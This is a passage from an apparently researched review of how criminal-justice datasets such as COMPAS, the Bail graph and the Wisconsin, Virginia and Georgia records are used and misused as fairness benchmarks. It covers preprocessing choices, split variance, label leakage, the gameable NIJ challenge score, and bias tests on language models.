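The federal government has since tried to discourage states and localities from ending cash bail. In an August 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the attorney general to list those that had substantially eliminated it for crimes posing a clear threat to public safety, and directed federal agencies to identify funding they could suspend or end in those places. A separate order sought to end cashless release in Washington, D.C. These orders concern money bail rather than risk scores, and a president can't rewrite a state's bail law. That fall, North Carolina restricted release for people charged with violent offenses, and Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment requiring judges to deny bail in certain serious felony cases.

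In 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with a system based on risk assessment. Counties could still use risk scores, but another law, SB 36, requires agencies to validate pretrial instruments. The law's definition of validation, quoted in a report by Sacramento County Probation (2022), covers an instrument's accuracy in predicting missed court dates and new offenses, and any "disparate effect or bias" in the instrument. Such a validation does not test how judges respond to the scores.

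## How fairness papers use these files and what their results show

Most machine-learning papers that use these records do so to show that a new method makes predictions fairer, not to study courts. The COMPAS file is free, small and familiar to reviewers, and so is the Bail graph, although it has probably been misdescribed.

### The usual experiment

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, present a way to train fair models when the data give race for only some people. They tested it mainly on voter records and repeated the test on COMPAS in an appendix. The steps are typical:

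1. Download ProPublica's file and apply its filters, which left 6,128 people.
2. Choose the inputs. They used eight, including prior offenses, age group, length of stay in jail and the COMPAS score itself.
3. Choose the target, a new arrest within two years. About 45 percent of the people had one.
4. Reduce race to two groups, here Black and not Black.
5. Train a model on a random 80 percent of the rows and test it on the other 20 percent.
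6. Report accuracy and the gap between the groups, then repeat with other random splits. They used ten.

An ordinary logistic regression was right 69 percent of the time. Without a fairness constraint, the models had a gap between groups of 21 points in false positive rates, and gaps of 28 to 29 points in true positive rates and in the share labeled high risk. The new method met its fairness targets in all 12 settings, while one rival method and a simple baseline each met them in 3.

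A court would object to parts of this setup. One input is how long a person stays in jail, which a judge could not know when deciding on release. The appendix also describes the file as the data used to train COMPAS, but ProPublica assembled it to check scores that COMPAS had already produced. These mistakes matter less if the only purpose is to compare methods.

### How often researchers use the COMPAS file

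*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* covers 558 fairness papers from 2014 to June 2021. COMPAS appeared in 81 of them, about one in seven. The only dataset used more often was Adult, a set of 1994 census records used to predict income, which appeared in 118. German Credit came third with 35. More than 100 of the survey's 226 datasets appeared only once.

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) includes a smaller count, for 2023, of the datasets used in group fairness papers from two major conferences. COMPAS accounted for 8 of 64 uses (12.5 percent), behind Adult with 13 and Folktables, a newer collection of census data, with 10. COMPAS's share was 24.6 percent in the paper's main sample, which covers papers up to 2021. But the main sample included only classification experiments on tabular data, where COMPAS is most useful, so the real decline is probably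 smaller.

### The case against these benchmarks

Bao and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and criminal justice researchers, argued in 2021 that nobody should use criminal justice data as a generic test of new fairness methods. Part of their argument is that such tests normally treat the recorded outcomes as correct, although these files have label bias, unreliable race columns and missing outcomes. A method may therefore score better only because it reproduces the errors more closely. Some researchers add artificial errors to the COMPAS labels to see whether a method can handle them, which assumes that the original labels were correct.

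Local officials decide what a score means, so better data would not solve the whole problem. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10 percent on one instrument to 42 percent on another. Cook County, Illinois, adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2015 with a rule that recommended detention for people with the highest scores, a use that the assessment's 2020 guidelines rule out.

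The choice of target also involves a value judgment. A model that predicts new arrests suits a court that wants to prevent crime by detaining people, rather than one that wants to help them return for their hearings. A researcher who copies the target from an earlier paper adopts that goal, perhaps without noticing.

Bao and colleagues blame the way computer science conferences work for much of this. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment that reviewers request, but access to restricted court data can take months. Once an influential paper has used COMPAS, later authors risk rejection if they leave it out, so they repeat even flawed experiments. This explanation is based on the group's experience rather than a survey of authors, but it is consistent with the usage counts.

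Researchers working in a hurry can get the meaning of a column backwards. One of the group reviewed several papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, because the file codes it as 1. Other papers describe "granted bail" as the good outcome, although many people who are granted bail can't pay it and stay in jail.

Bao and colleagues worry most that readers will take a benchmark result as advice. A paper that reports fairer recidivism predictions may seem to recommend that courts use the new method, when it has shown only that certain metrics changed on one county's old records. They don't oppose all use of the data, and they encourage researchers to work with people who know how courts operate.

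### The defense that a shared file allows comparison

Running several methods on the same file can help readers compare them, even if the results show nothing about courts. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues use COMPAS roughly this way in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022). Their method lets a user choose a compromise between calibration and the two balance conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues proved incompatible with it. They acknowledge the criticism of COMPAS as a benchmark but use it because Kleinberg and colleagues built their argument on the COMPAS case and because they want to compare results.

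That is a reasonable purpose, but Zehlike and colleagues also draw conclusions about COMPAS itself. They find that its accuracy rarely exceeds 60 percent for scores from 4 to 7, and they expect a well-calibrated instrument to be right at least 90 percent of the time when it gives a score of 10. That expectation treats a score of 10 as a probability of at least 90 percent, but the score is only a rank within a reference population. Despite the caveat, this is the kind of misreading that Bao and colleagues describe.

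The defense also depends on two assumptions that researchers can check. The first is that papers that report using COMPAS all used the same data. The second is that the method that performs best on one split of the rows also performs best on other splits, and preferably on other datasets.

### Different versions of the same data

ProPublica's filters leave 6,172 people. Elzayn and colleagues say they followed ProPublica but have 6,128, and another widely used version has 6,167. Other papers use all 7,214 rows of the two-year file. Barenstein points out that researchers generally took ProPublica's files as they were, so most of these versions probably also lack the cutoff that ProPublica left out.

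The treatment of race varies more. Simson and colleagues examined 69 papers that used COMPAS and could work out how 59 of them had handled the race column. They found eight approaches. Thirty-eight papers dropped some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the column as it was. Only that paper kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. In 53 papers, only two groups remained.

ProPublica's 7,214-row file shows how much this choice matters. The table uses the original COMPAS labels and gives each gap in percentage points.

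| Groups compared | Gap in base rate | Gap in share labeled high risk | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white, others dropped | 12 | 24 | 21 |
| Black and everyone else | 13 | 26 | 23 |
| Everyone else and white | 9 | 17 | 14 |

Putting Hispanic, Asian and other defendants in the same group as Black defendants cuts the statistical parity difference from 24 to 17 points without changing anyone's score. Researchers could report a drop that large as a success for a new method.

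Readers often can't tell which choices a researcher made. Simson and colleagues checked 262 prediction experiments on various datasets and found that half did not clearly identify their inputs. Code was available for only 39 percent of the 280 experiments in their full sample.

They tested whether such choices change which model looks best, using a Portuguese bank's telemarketing records, which nine papers had prepared in seven ways. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings). The fairness rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04, so a model's fairness rank in one version was almost no help in predicting its rank in another.

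This result may exaggerate the problem for COMPAS. Some of the bank papers compared age groups, while others compared occupations or married and unmarried people, and a model can be fair across age groups but unfair across occupations. COMPAS papers mostly look at race. The rankings were also steadier when Simson and colleagues used statistical parity.

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested one fairness method with the full racial categories and with just two groups. This choice changed accuracy for some of the models combined with the method, but hardly affected fairness. *FairPrep* (2019) found that data cleaning and stricter evaluation can change how well fairness methods work.

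*FFB* (2023) proposes a single standard procedure for preparing and splitting the data, which would make published numbers easier to compare. But if the standard version merges everyone who isn't white into one group, the results of every paper that uses it will depend on that decision.

### The luck of the split

Friedler and colleagues compared several fairness methods on five datasets, two of which came from ProPublica's COMPAS data. They ran every method on the same prepared data and the same ten random splits. No method was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset, and the fairness of a single method could vary greatly from one split to the next. They recommend reporting results from several splits.

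One test split isn't enough to compare methods reliably. A fifth of the COMPAS file contains about 300 Black defendants and 370 other defendants who had no new arrest. If a model's false positive rate is 30 percent for the Black defendants and 15 percent for the others, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Comparisons between two methods tested on the same people are more precise because the methods share some of this error, but an improvement of one or two points on a single split is still weak evidence of a real difference.

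Many papers now repeat the experiment. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022), for example, uses ten random splits and then a significance test. This makes the result depend less on any one split. But all ten splits reuse the same people, so the ten results aren't independent, and differences will too easily come out as "significant" in an ordinary test.

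### When the model's answer is a coin toss

A model can also change when the researcher trains it on a slightly different sample. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much this affects individual people. They drew 101 random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each, and had all 101 models predict the outcomes of the same test defendants. For each defendant, they then calculated how often two of the models agree:

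self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

B is the number of models, B₀ is the number that predict no new arrest for a given person, and B₁ is the number that predict one. If 101 models split 51 to 50, self-consistency is about 0.5, and the person's prediction depends on which model the researcher trained. Self-consistency reaches 0.75 only if at least 87 of the 101 models agree.

Nearly a quarter of the COMPAS defendants had a self-consistency of about 0.5 with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and about half were below 0.7. Logistic regression was much steadier, with fewer than a quarter of defendants below 0.75. The instability was almost the same for white and non-white defendants, so comparing group averages would not reveal it.

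Cooper and colleagues then combined the models and withheld predictions when the models disagreed too much. For random forests, this lowered error rates from about 36 to 24 percent but left more than half of the defendants without a prediction.

The study's best-known conclusion is that most common benchmarks are close to fair when researchers average over many models, even without a fairness method. If so, many papers report fixes for gaps that arose by chance from training a single model. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the study's tables show racial gaps of only about 2 percentage points in both false positive and false negative rates.

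Those two figures don't follow the usual definitions, however. In the tables, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its total error rate, so they must be shares of the whole group. Readers can convert them to the usual rates using the other numbers in the same tables.

| Average logistic regression model | Non-white | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, share of whole group | 14.7% | 12.6% | 2 |
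| False positive rate, usual definition | 29% | 21% | 8 |
| False negatives, share of whole group | 18.3% | 20.7% | 2 |
| False negative rate, usual definition | 37% | 53% | 16 |
| Share labeled high risk | 45.3% | 30.8% | 15 |

By the usual fairness definitions, the average model has large racial gaps, even though grouping all non-white defendants together tends to make the gaps smaller. The combined model that declines uncertain cases has gaps of about 9 and 21 points, and its statistical parity difference rises to 19 points. Training variation therefore doesn't account for the racial gaps in COMPAS predictions.

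The finding about individual defendants still holds, because self-consistency doesn't use these error rates or the recorded outcomes. Cooper and colleagues also found that models trained on the same benchmark can differ widely from one another in their error rates for each group. A researcher who compares a fairness method with one ordinary model may be measuring little more than that variation.

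### How little there is to predict

One reason for the instability is that the data in the file don't predict new arrests very well. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked people recruited online to do the same prediction task as COMPAS. Each of the 400 participants read short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants that gave age, sex, current charge and criminal history but not race. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

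The participants' majority answers for 1,000 defendants were 67 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS on the same people. The average participant was 62 percent accurate. The participants also made errors like those of COMPAS. Among defendants who were not arrested again, they wrongly predicted a new arrest for 37 percent of Black defendants and 27 percent of white defendants. Telling a second group of participants each defendant's race made little difference.

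Dressel and Farid then trained a simple model on two inputs, age and number of prior convictions. It was right 67 percent of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS, and a more complex model with seven inputs did no better.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the human experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms did better than people on the study's three other datasets. The difference was especially large when participants didn't get immediate feedback, which judges rarely get. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more detailed information about each person. The follow-up weakens the claim that untrained people generally predict as well as algorithms, but it doesn't show that a complicated model can do much better on the COMPAS file than one that uses only age and prior convictions.

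Accuracy looks even less impressive after correcting for ProPublica's missing cutoff. About 36 percent of people in the corrected file have a new arrest, so predicting "no new arrest" for everyone is right 64 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS. COMPAS scores still separate higher-risk people from lower-risk ones, but a new method has little room to stand out on accuracy.

Weak prediction also makes it easy to reduce a fairness gap with little loss of accuracy. Suppose a test set has 1,200 people, 600 of them Black, and a model gives many of them a 55 percent chance of a new arrest, just enough for a high-risk label. A researcher relabels 60 Black defendants with this score as low risk. If the probabilities are right, an average of 33 of the 60 labels were correct before the change and 27 are correct after it, a loss of six correct predictions. The share of Black defendants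 labeled high risk falls by 10 points, while accuracy falls by half a point, well within the margin of error.

The paper can then report a much fairer model with almost no loss of accuracy. This may be a sensible trade-off, but almost any method that moves people across the cutoff could achieve it on this file. The result doesn't show that the method would do as well on data where most predictions are more certain.

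### Testing language models on COMPAS records

Researchers have also used COMPAS records to test language models for bias. They turn each row into a short description, such as "a 24-year-old man with three prior offenses and a felony charge," and ask the model whether the person will be arrested again within two years. They can score the answers as they would any other classifier's predictions.

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, tested GPT-3.5 on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. In general, it had larger gaps between groups than ordinary models such as random forests. Showing it solved examples or training it further on the data reduced the gaps only moderately. Reversing the correct answers in the examples reduced them substantially, which suggests that the bias came partly from the model's original training. GPT-3.5 is several generations old,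 so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current models.

Scoring a language model against ProPublica's outcomes keeps the problems with those outcomes and adds new ones. The wording of the question can change the results. The file and the controversy around it have been online since 2016, so a model may have seen both in training. Some models may refuse to predict whether a person will commit a crime. If they refuse more often for one race, a racial gap calculated from the remaining answers can be misleading for the same reason as one calculated only from released defendants.

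Another kind of test doesn't use the recorded outcomes. The researcher changes only the word "Black" to "white" in each description and counts how many answers change. If this changes 100 more answers out of 1,000 than repeating the same question does, the model is using race, no matter how unreliable the arrest records are. This is a better use of the COMPAS file than most, because the test needs realistic descriptions of defendants but no correct answers. It can't detect bias based on other facts, such as the number of prior arrests, and a model that passes may still predict badly.

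## Newer datasets and rules for choosing one

Researchers have better-documented alternatives to the COMPAS file and the Bail graph. Four of the main ones come from state records. The Virginia and New York data concern bail. The Wisconsin and Georgia data concern people who had already been convicted, so researchers can't use them to test a rule for pretrial release.

| | People | Size and years | Outcome | Access |
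|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Pretrial Data Project | Adults charged with a crime | 22,986 people charged in October 2017 | Missed court date or new offense before the case ended | Free download |
| New York State pretrial release data | People arraigned on criminal charges | Hundreds of thousands of cases since 2020 | Warrant for a missed court date, or new arrest | Free download |
| WCLD (Wisconsin) | People convicted of a crime | 1,476,967 cases from 2000 to 2018 | New offense within two years of the judgment | Free for academic research |
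| Georgia challenge data | People released from prison on parole | 25,835 people released from 2013 to 2015 | New arrest within one, two or three years | Free download |

### The bail data from Virginia and New York

The Virginia State Crime Commission combined records from courts, jails, pretrial agencies and the state police. It followed each defendant until the case closed or 2018 ended, whichever came first. The file has more than 700 columns and shows who was indigent. It includes people who stayed in jail, so a researcher can calculate bounds for their missing outcomes. Unlike the COMPAS file, it has all the inputs to two risk assessment instruments, the Public Safety Assessment and Virginia's own pretrial tool, so anyone can recalculate the scores.

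The main weakness is that everyone in the file was charged in the same month. As in SCPS, follow-up ends with the case, so its length varies from person to person. The race column lists Hispanic defendants as white.

New York's data are larger and more recent. State law requires the court system to publish the charge, the release decision, any bail amount and whether the court issued a warrant for a missed court date. The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services adds prior convictions and new arrests. The records also name the judge, so researchers can compare lenient and strict judges in courts that rotate them.

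However, the period is difficult to study because the state's limits on cash bail took effect in January 2020, the pandemic disrupted the courts a few months later, and legislators have since amended the bail law several times.

### Wisconsin's convicted defendants

For *WCLD*, Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) paid $12,500 for a year's access to Wisconsin's court records and turned them into a table for machine learning. Each row is a case that ended in conviction. The table includes about 333,000 cases with Black defendants, 102,000 with Hispanic defendants and 64,000 with Native American defendants. The 6,172-row COMPAS subset has only 11 Native Americans.

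The two-year follow-up period starts at the judgment, even if the person then goes to jail and has less time to reoffend. For sentences of more than 180 days, Ash and colleagues treat the outcome as missing, which affects 13 percent of cases with Black defendants and 7 percent of those with white defendants. They couldn't measure time in custody directly because they had no jail or prison records.

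Other faults come from the court records. New offenses outside Wisconsin don't appear, and new cases that were dismissed apparently don't count either, because the dataset uses no information from dismissed cases. Older records are incomplete, so the number of prior offenses is probably too low for people convicted in the early 2000s. The separate column for violent recidivism relies on GPT-4, which sorted about 45,000 charge descriptions into violent and nonviolent. Nobody measured its accuracy, and it sometimes classified the same charge inconsistently.

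One person can also have several cases. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a model may do well partly by recognizing the person. Ash and colleagues therefore provide a split that keeps all of a defendant's cases in the same set.

### Changing the data but not the model

The Wisconsin dataset is large enough for researchers to alter the data and compare the results. In *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Goel and Ash (2022) trained the same two kinds of model, logistic regression and boosted decision trees, on many altered versions of the data, whereas most fairness papers keep the data fixed and try a new model. The inputs were sex, age, type of offense and prior offenses. On the unaltered data, the boosted trees were 66 percent accurate, with a false positive rate of 24.5 percent for Black defendants and 21.6 percent for white defendants. This gap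 of about 3 points is far smaller than the 21-point gap for COMPAS scores in Broward County.

Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 cases didn't help by itself. It changed nothing for logistic regression and usually moved the racial gaps for boosted trees by less than a point.

Balancing the groups didn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues made five versions of the training data with different group sizes and recidivism rates. In one, they removed white defendants until the two groups had the same size and the same recidivism rate. This version produced the largest racial gaps of the five, and they couldn't explain why.

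The year of the data mattered more. They trained models on two consecutive years and tested them on two later years, repeating this across the whole period. The gap in false positive rates fell from about 8 points in the earliest data to less than 2 in the latest, while the models ranked people about equally well throughout. Some of this change may come from the records rather than the courts, since the average number of recorded prior offenses was about four times as high in 2018 as in 2000.

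Training separate boosted trees for each race widened the gap in false positive rates from 3 points to almost 10. The rate fell to 19.8 percent for white defendants and rose to 29.5 percent for Black defendants. Accuracy stayed the same for white defendants and rose by less than a point for Black defendants. Adding race as an input to a single model also widened the gaps, while adding neighborhood data narrowed them. A 2019 study by Ranae Jabri found that neighborhood data had the opposite effect in the COMPAS file, so neither neighborhood result is a general rule.

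Most of the racial disparity was in criminal traffic cases, which make up a quarter of the data. About 43 percent of these cases are for driving with a suspended or revoked license. For felonies and misdemeanors, the gaps were small and often favored Black defendants. A researcher who drops traffic cases, as ProPublica did with ordinary traffic tickets, could therefore reach a very different conclusion about the same courts and model.

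In nearly all of these experiments, accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the changes in fairness. The study covers two simple kinds of model in one state, but it is good evidence that a fairness gap measured on one version of a dataset may not hold for another.

### The Georgia data and the fairness prize

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, offered $723,000 in prizes for the best forecasts of who would be arrested again while on parole in Georgia. The agency's report, White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, explains the rules. Teams received outcomes for 18,028 people and had to forecast them for another 7,807, one year at a time. Some prizes were for accuracy alone. Others were for a score that also took racial fairness into account:

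score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black parolees − FPR for white parolees|).

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. The false positive rate (FPR) requires a yes-or-no prediction, so the Institute counted every forecast of 0.5 or more as a prediction of arrest.

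The 0.5 threshold made the penalty easy to avoid. Few forecasts reached it because only about 30 percent of parolees had a new arrest in the first year. A team could lower those few forecasts to 0.4999, leaving no false positives in either group and therefore no gap to penalize.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 parolees are arrested again. Of the 700 who aren't, 400 are Black and 300 are white. A model gives 100 people a forecast of 0.6, and 60 of them are arrested again.

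| | Original forecasts | Forecasts capped at 0.4999 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| False positive rate, Black parolees | 28/400 = 7% | 0% |
| False positive rate, white parolees | 12/300 = 4% | 0% |
| Challenge score | 0.810 × 0.97 = 0.786 | 0.809 × 1 = 0.809 |
| People arrested again who had a high-risk label | 60 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The cap barely reduces accuracy. For someone with a 60 percent chance of arrest, the expected squared error is 0.24 with a forecast of 0.6 and 0.25 with a forecast of 0.5. The cap adds that 0.01 for a tenth of the people, which raises the average error across everyone by 0.001. The capped model gets a much better score, although it no longer identifies anyone as high risk.

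In *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, Mohler and Porter (2021) tested this by training several models on half of the 18,028 records and evaluating them on the other half. The models' Brier scores were all 0.192 or 0.193, but their challenge scores ranged from 0.787 to 0.808. Capping an ordinary model's forecasts worked at least as well as more sophisticated fairness methods. Mohler and Porter had also entered the challenge with a team called PASDA, which capped its forecasts for women but not for men. It came first, third and second in the three fairness contests for women, and never reached the top five for men. In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) report that one winning team admitted it had "gamed" the metric.

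A forecast with almost no information could also score well. If a team had given every woman a 20.6 percent chance of arrest in the first year, the average in the training data, it would have scored about 0.829. In the National Institute of Justice's official results, the winner scored 0.845 and the fifth-place team 0.841.

The penalty could also depend on a single person. In the third year, a team called TrueFit had the most accurate forecasts for women. With no penalty it would have scored 0.8861 and won the fairness prize, but it didn't make the top five, who all had no penalty and scored at least 0.8821. The test data for that year had only about 166 Black women with no new arrest. If TrueFit had given one of them a forecast of 0.5 or more, and had not done so for any white woman with no new arrest, the gap would have been 0.6 percentage points and its score would have dropped to 0.881.

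A lower threshold would have made the penalty harder to avoid. Mohler and Porter also suggest reporting false positive and false negative rates at several thresholds instead of a single score. A team that labeled nobody high risk would then have a false negative rate of 100 percent, which readers would notice.

The scoring flaw doesn't affect the data, which remain useful for other tests. Mohler (2024), in *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset*, recommends them as an alternative or a complement to the COMPAS file, partly because the Institute published a fixed split into training and test data. The fixed split lets researchers compare results across papers, but it also makes it easier for a method to outperform others by chance.

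### Tests that don't use criminal records

A researcher who only wants to compare fairness methods may not need court data. In 2021 Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt, John Miller and Ludwig Schmidt built Folktables, a collection of five prediction tasks based on US census data, covering income, employment, health coverage, commuting time and housing. Its labels don't depend on police decisions, and readers are unlikely to mistake results from it for advice to judges. But a method that works on census data may fail on court data, where outcomes are missing for people in jail.

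Researchers testing graph methods have fewer alternatives to the Bail graph, whose edges are artificial. In *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, Sasaki (2025) built three larger graphs from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, which are public databases of facts. Each node is a person, and the edges are recorded relationships such as parent and child. The task is to predict each person's occupation, and the sensitive attribute is nationality or gender.

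In these graphs, more accurate predictions generally came with larger gaps between groups, whereas on the Bail graph they often came with smaller gaps. A method developed on the Bail graph might therefore seem to avoid a tradeoff that would appear elsewhere.

The new graphs are less informative than their size suggests. The DBpedia graph has 152,035 people, but by Sasaki's counts only 3,257 of them, about 2 percent, have both a label and a sensitive attribute. The new graphs also have little to do with any decision, since nobody needs a model to find out whether a well-known person is a politician or an entertainer.

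Synthetic data give a researcher more control. *FairCAT-generated datasets for benchmarking fairness-aware GNNs* (2026) is a set of artificial graphs that vary one property at a time:

- the split between the two groups, which is 50/50, 70/30 or 90/10
- the correlation between the sensitive attribute and another attribute, which is 0.05, 0.50 or 0.95
- the number of nodes, which ranges from about 33,000 to 8.4 million

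If a method's fairness gap grows only when the correlation rises, the researcher knows the cause, which is rarely possible with real data. The collection also has imitations of a credit dataset and a social network, but none of a court dataset. Synthetic graphs can show the conditions under which a method fails, but not how often those conditions occur in practice. They also need careful documentation. The largest graph's name mistakenly gives its size as 2²⁵ nodes, when it has 2²³, a quarter as many.

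### Rules for choosing a dataset

The most common proposal is to give every dataset a datasheet, a document answering standard questions about who collected the data, what each row represents, how the creators made the labels and what is missing. In 2022 Miri Zilka, Bradley Butcher and Adrian Weller published datasheets for 15 public American criminal justice datasets, including the COMPAS file and the Virginia data. Ash and colleagues point out that most of the court datasets in that survey are raw case records, so a researcher still has to construct the outcome variable.

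A datasheet can repeat an earlier mistake, so researchers should also trace the data to the original codebook and compare some simple counts. For the Bail graph, they can also compare how common each label is. Sasaki's counts show that 62 percent of people in the graph have the more common label, and Ross and colleagues' results from the North Carolina release data imply about 63 percent. Sasaki's count also strengthens the case for leakage, because always guessing the more common label would be right 62 percent of the time, which is even further below the published accuracy than the earlier estimate of 72 percent.

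The next step is to name the decision the model is meant to inform, because this determines whom the data should cover, when the follow-up should start and which inputs the model may use. Li and colleagues, for example, assumed that a judge would use their predictions at sentencing, so they started the follow-up at the judgment and included only convicted people. A bail model would need data on everyone charged, and could use only what the court knew at the first hearing.

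That rule about inputs is also the best protection against leaked labels. For each column, a researcher should ask whether its value could have changed after the prediction. The Georgia data fail this test. For the second and third years, the Institute added columns on jobs, drug tests and parole violations, but White and colleagues explain that these were averages over all three years of supervision.

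A model that predicts second-year arrests from employment averaged over three years is partly using the result of the arrest. Suppose two men work throughout their first year on parole. One is arrested at the start of the second year and spends the next two years in jail, while the other keeps his job. The first man was employed for a third of the three years and the second for all of them. When Ingram and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict arrests over all three years, its two most important inputs were the share of days employed and the number of jobs per year on parole. Steady work may well reduce crime, but these data can't separate that effect from the effect of arrests on employment.

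The last rule is to involve people who know the system. *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the Georgia challenge for encouraging entries from people with no such knowledge. One winning team described itself as engineers unfamiliar with research on recidivism and wrote that "the convict has the choice to come back to jail," which ignores parole violations and police discretion. Jegede and colleagues also argue that people in the data should be able to object to its use and have their records removed. Removal would protect them, but it could bias the data if some groups opted out more often. Consulting them about what the columns mean and how people might use the results doesn't carry that risk.

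Here is how the rules apply to the Georgia data.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a codebook? | Yes, and the Institute also explains how it prepared the data. |
| What decision could the data inform? | How closely to supervise someone on parole. Everyone had already been released, so the data can't show whom a parole board should release. |
| What does the outcome measure? | A new arrest for any felony or misdemeanor, so a trespass counts the same as an assault. |
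| Who or what is missing? | The Institute removed everyone not recorded as Black or white to protect their privacy. About 45 percent of rows lack at least one value. |
| Do any inputs leak the label? | Yes, the columns on activities during supervision. |
| How uncertain are the results? | If the false positive rate is about 5 percent for both races, the gap among women in the first-year test data has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. |
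| Did people who know the system help? | Georgia's agencies supplied the data, but there is no sign that the Institute consulted people on parole. |

Researchers could still use these data to forecast first-year arrests from what officials knew on the day of release. They would have to drop the supervision columns and report wide margins of error for women. Jegede and colleagues found that seven of the 26 winning papers questioned how reliable or useful the challenge's results were. One team advised against relying on any of the models because it believed all the best ones depended on leaked information.
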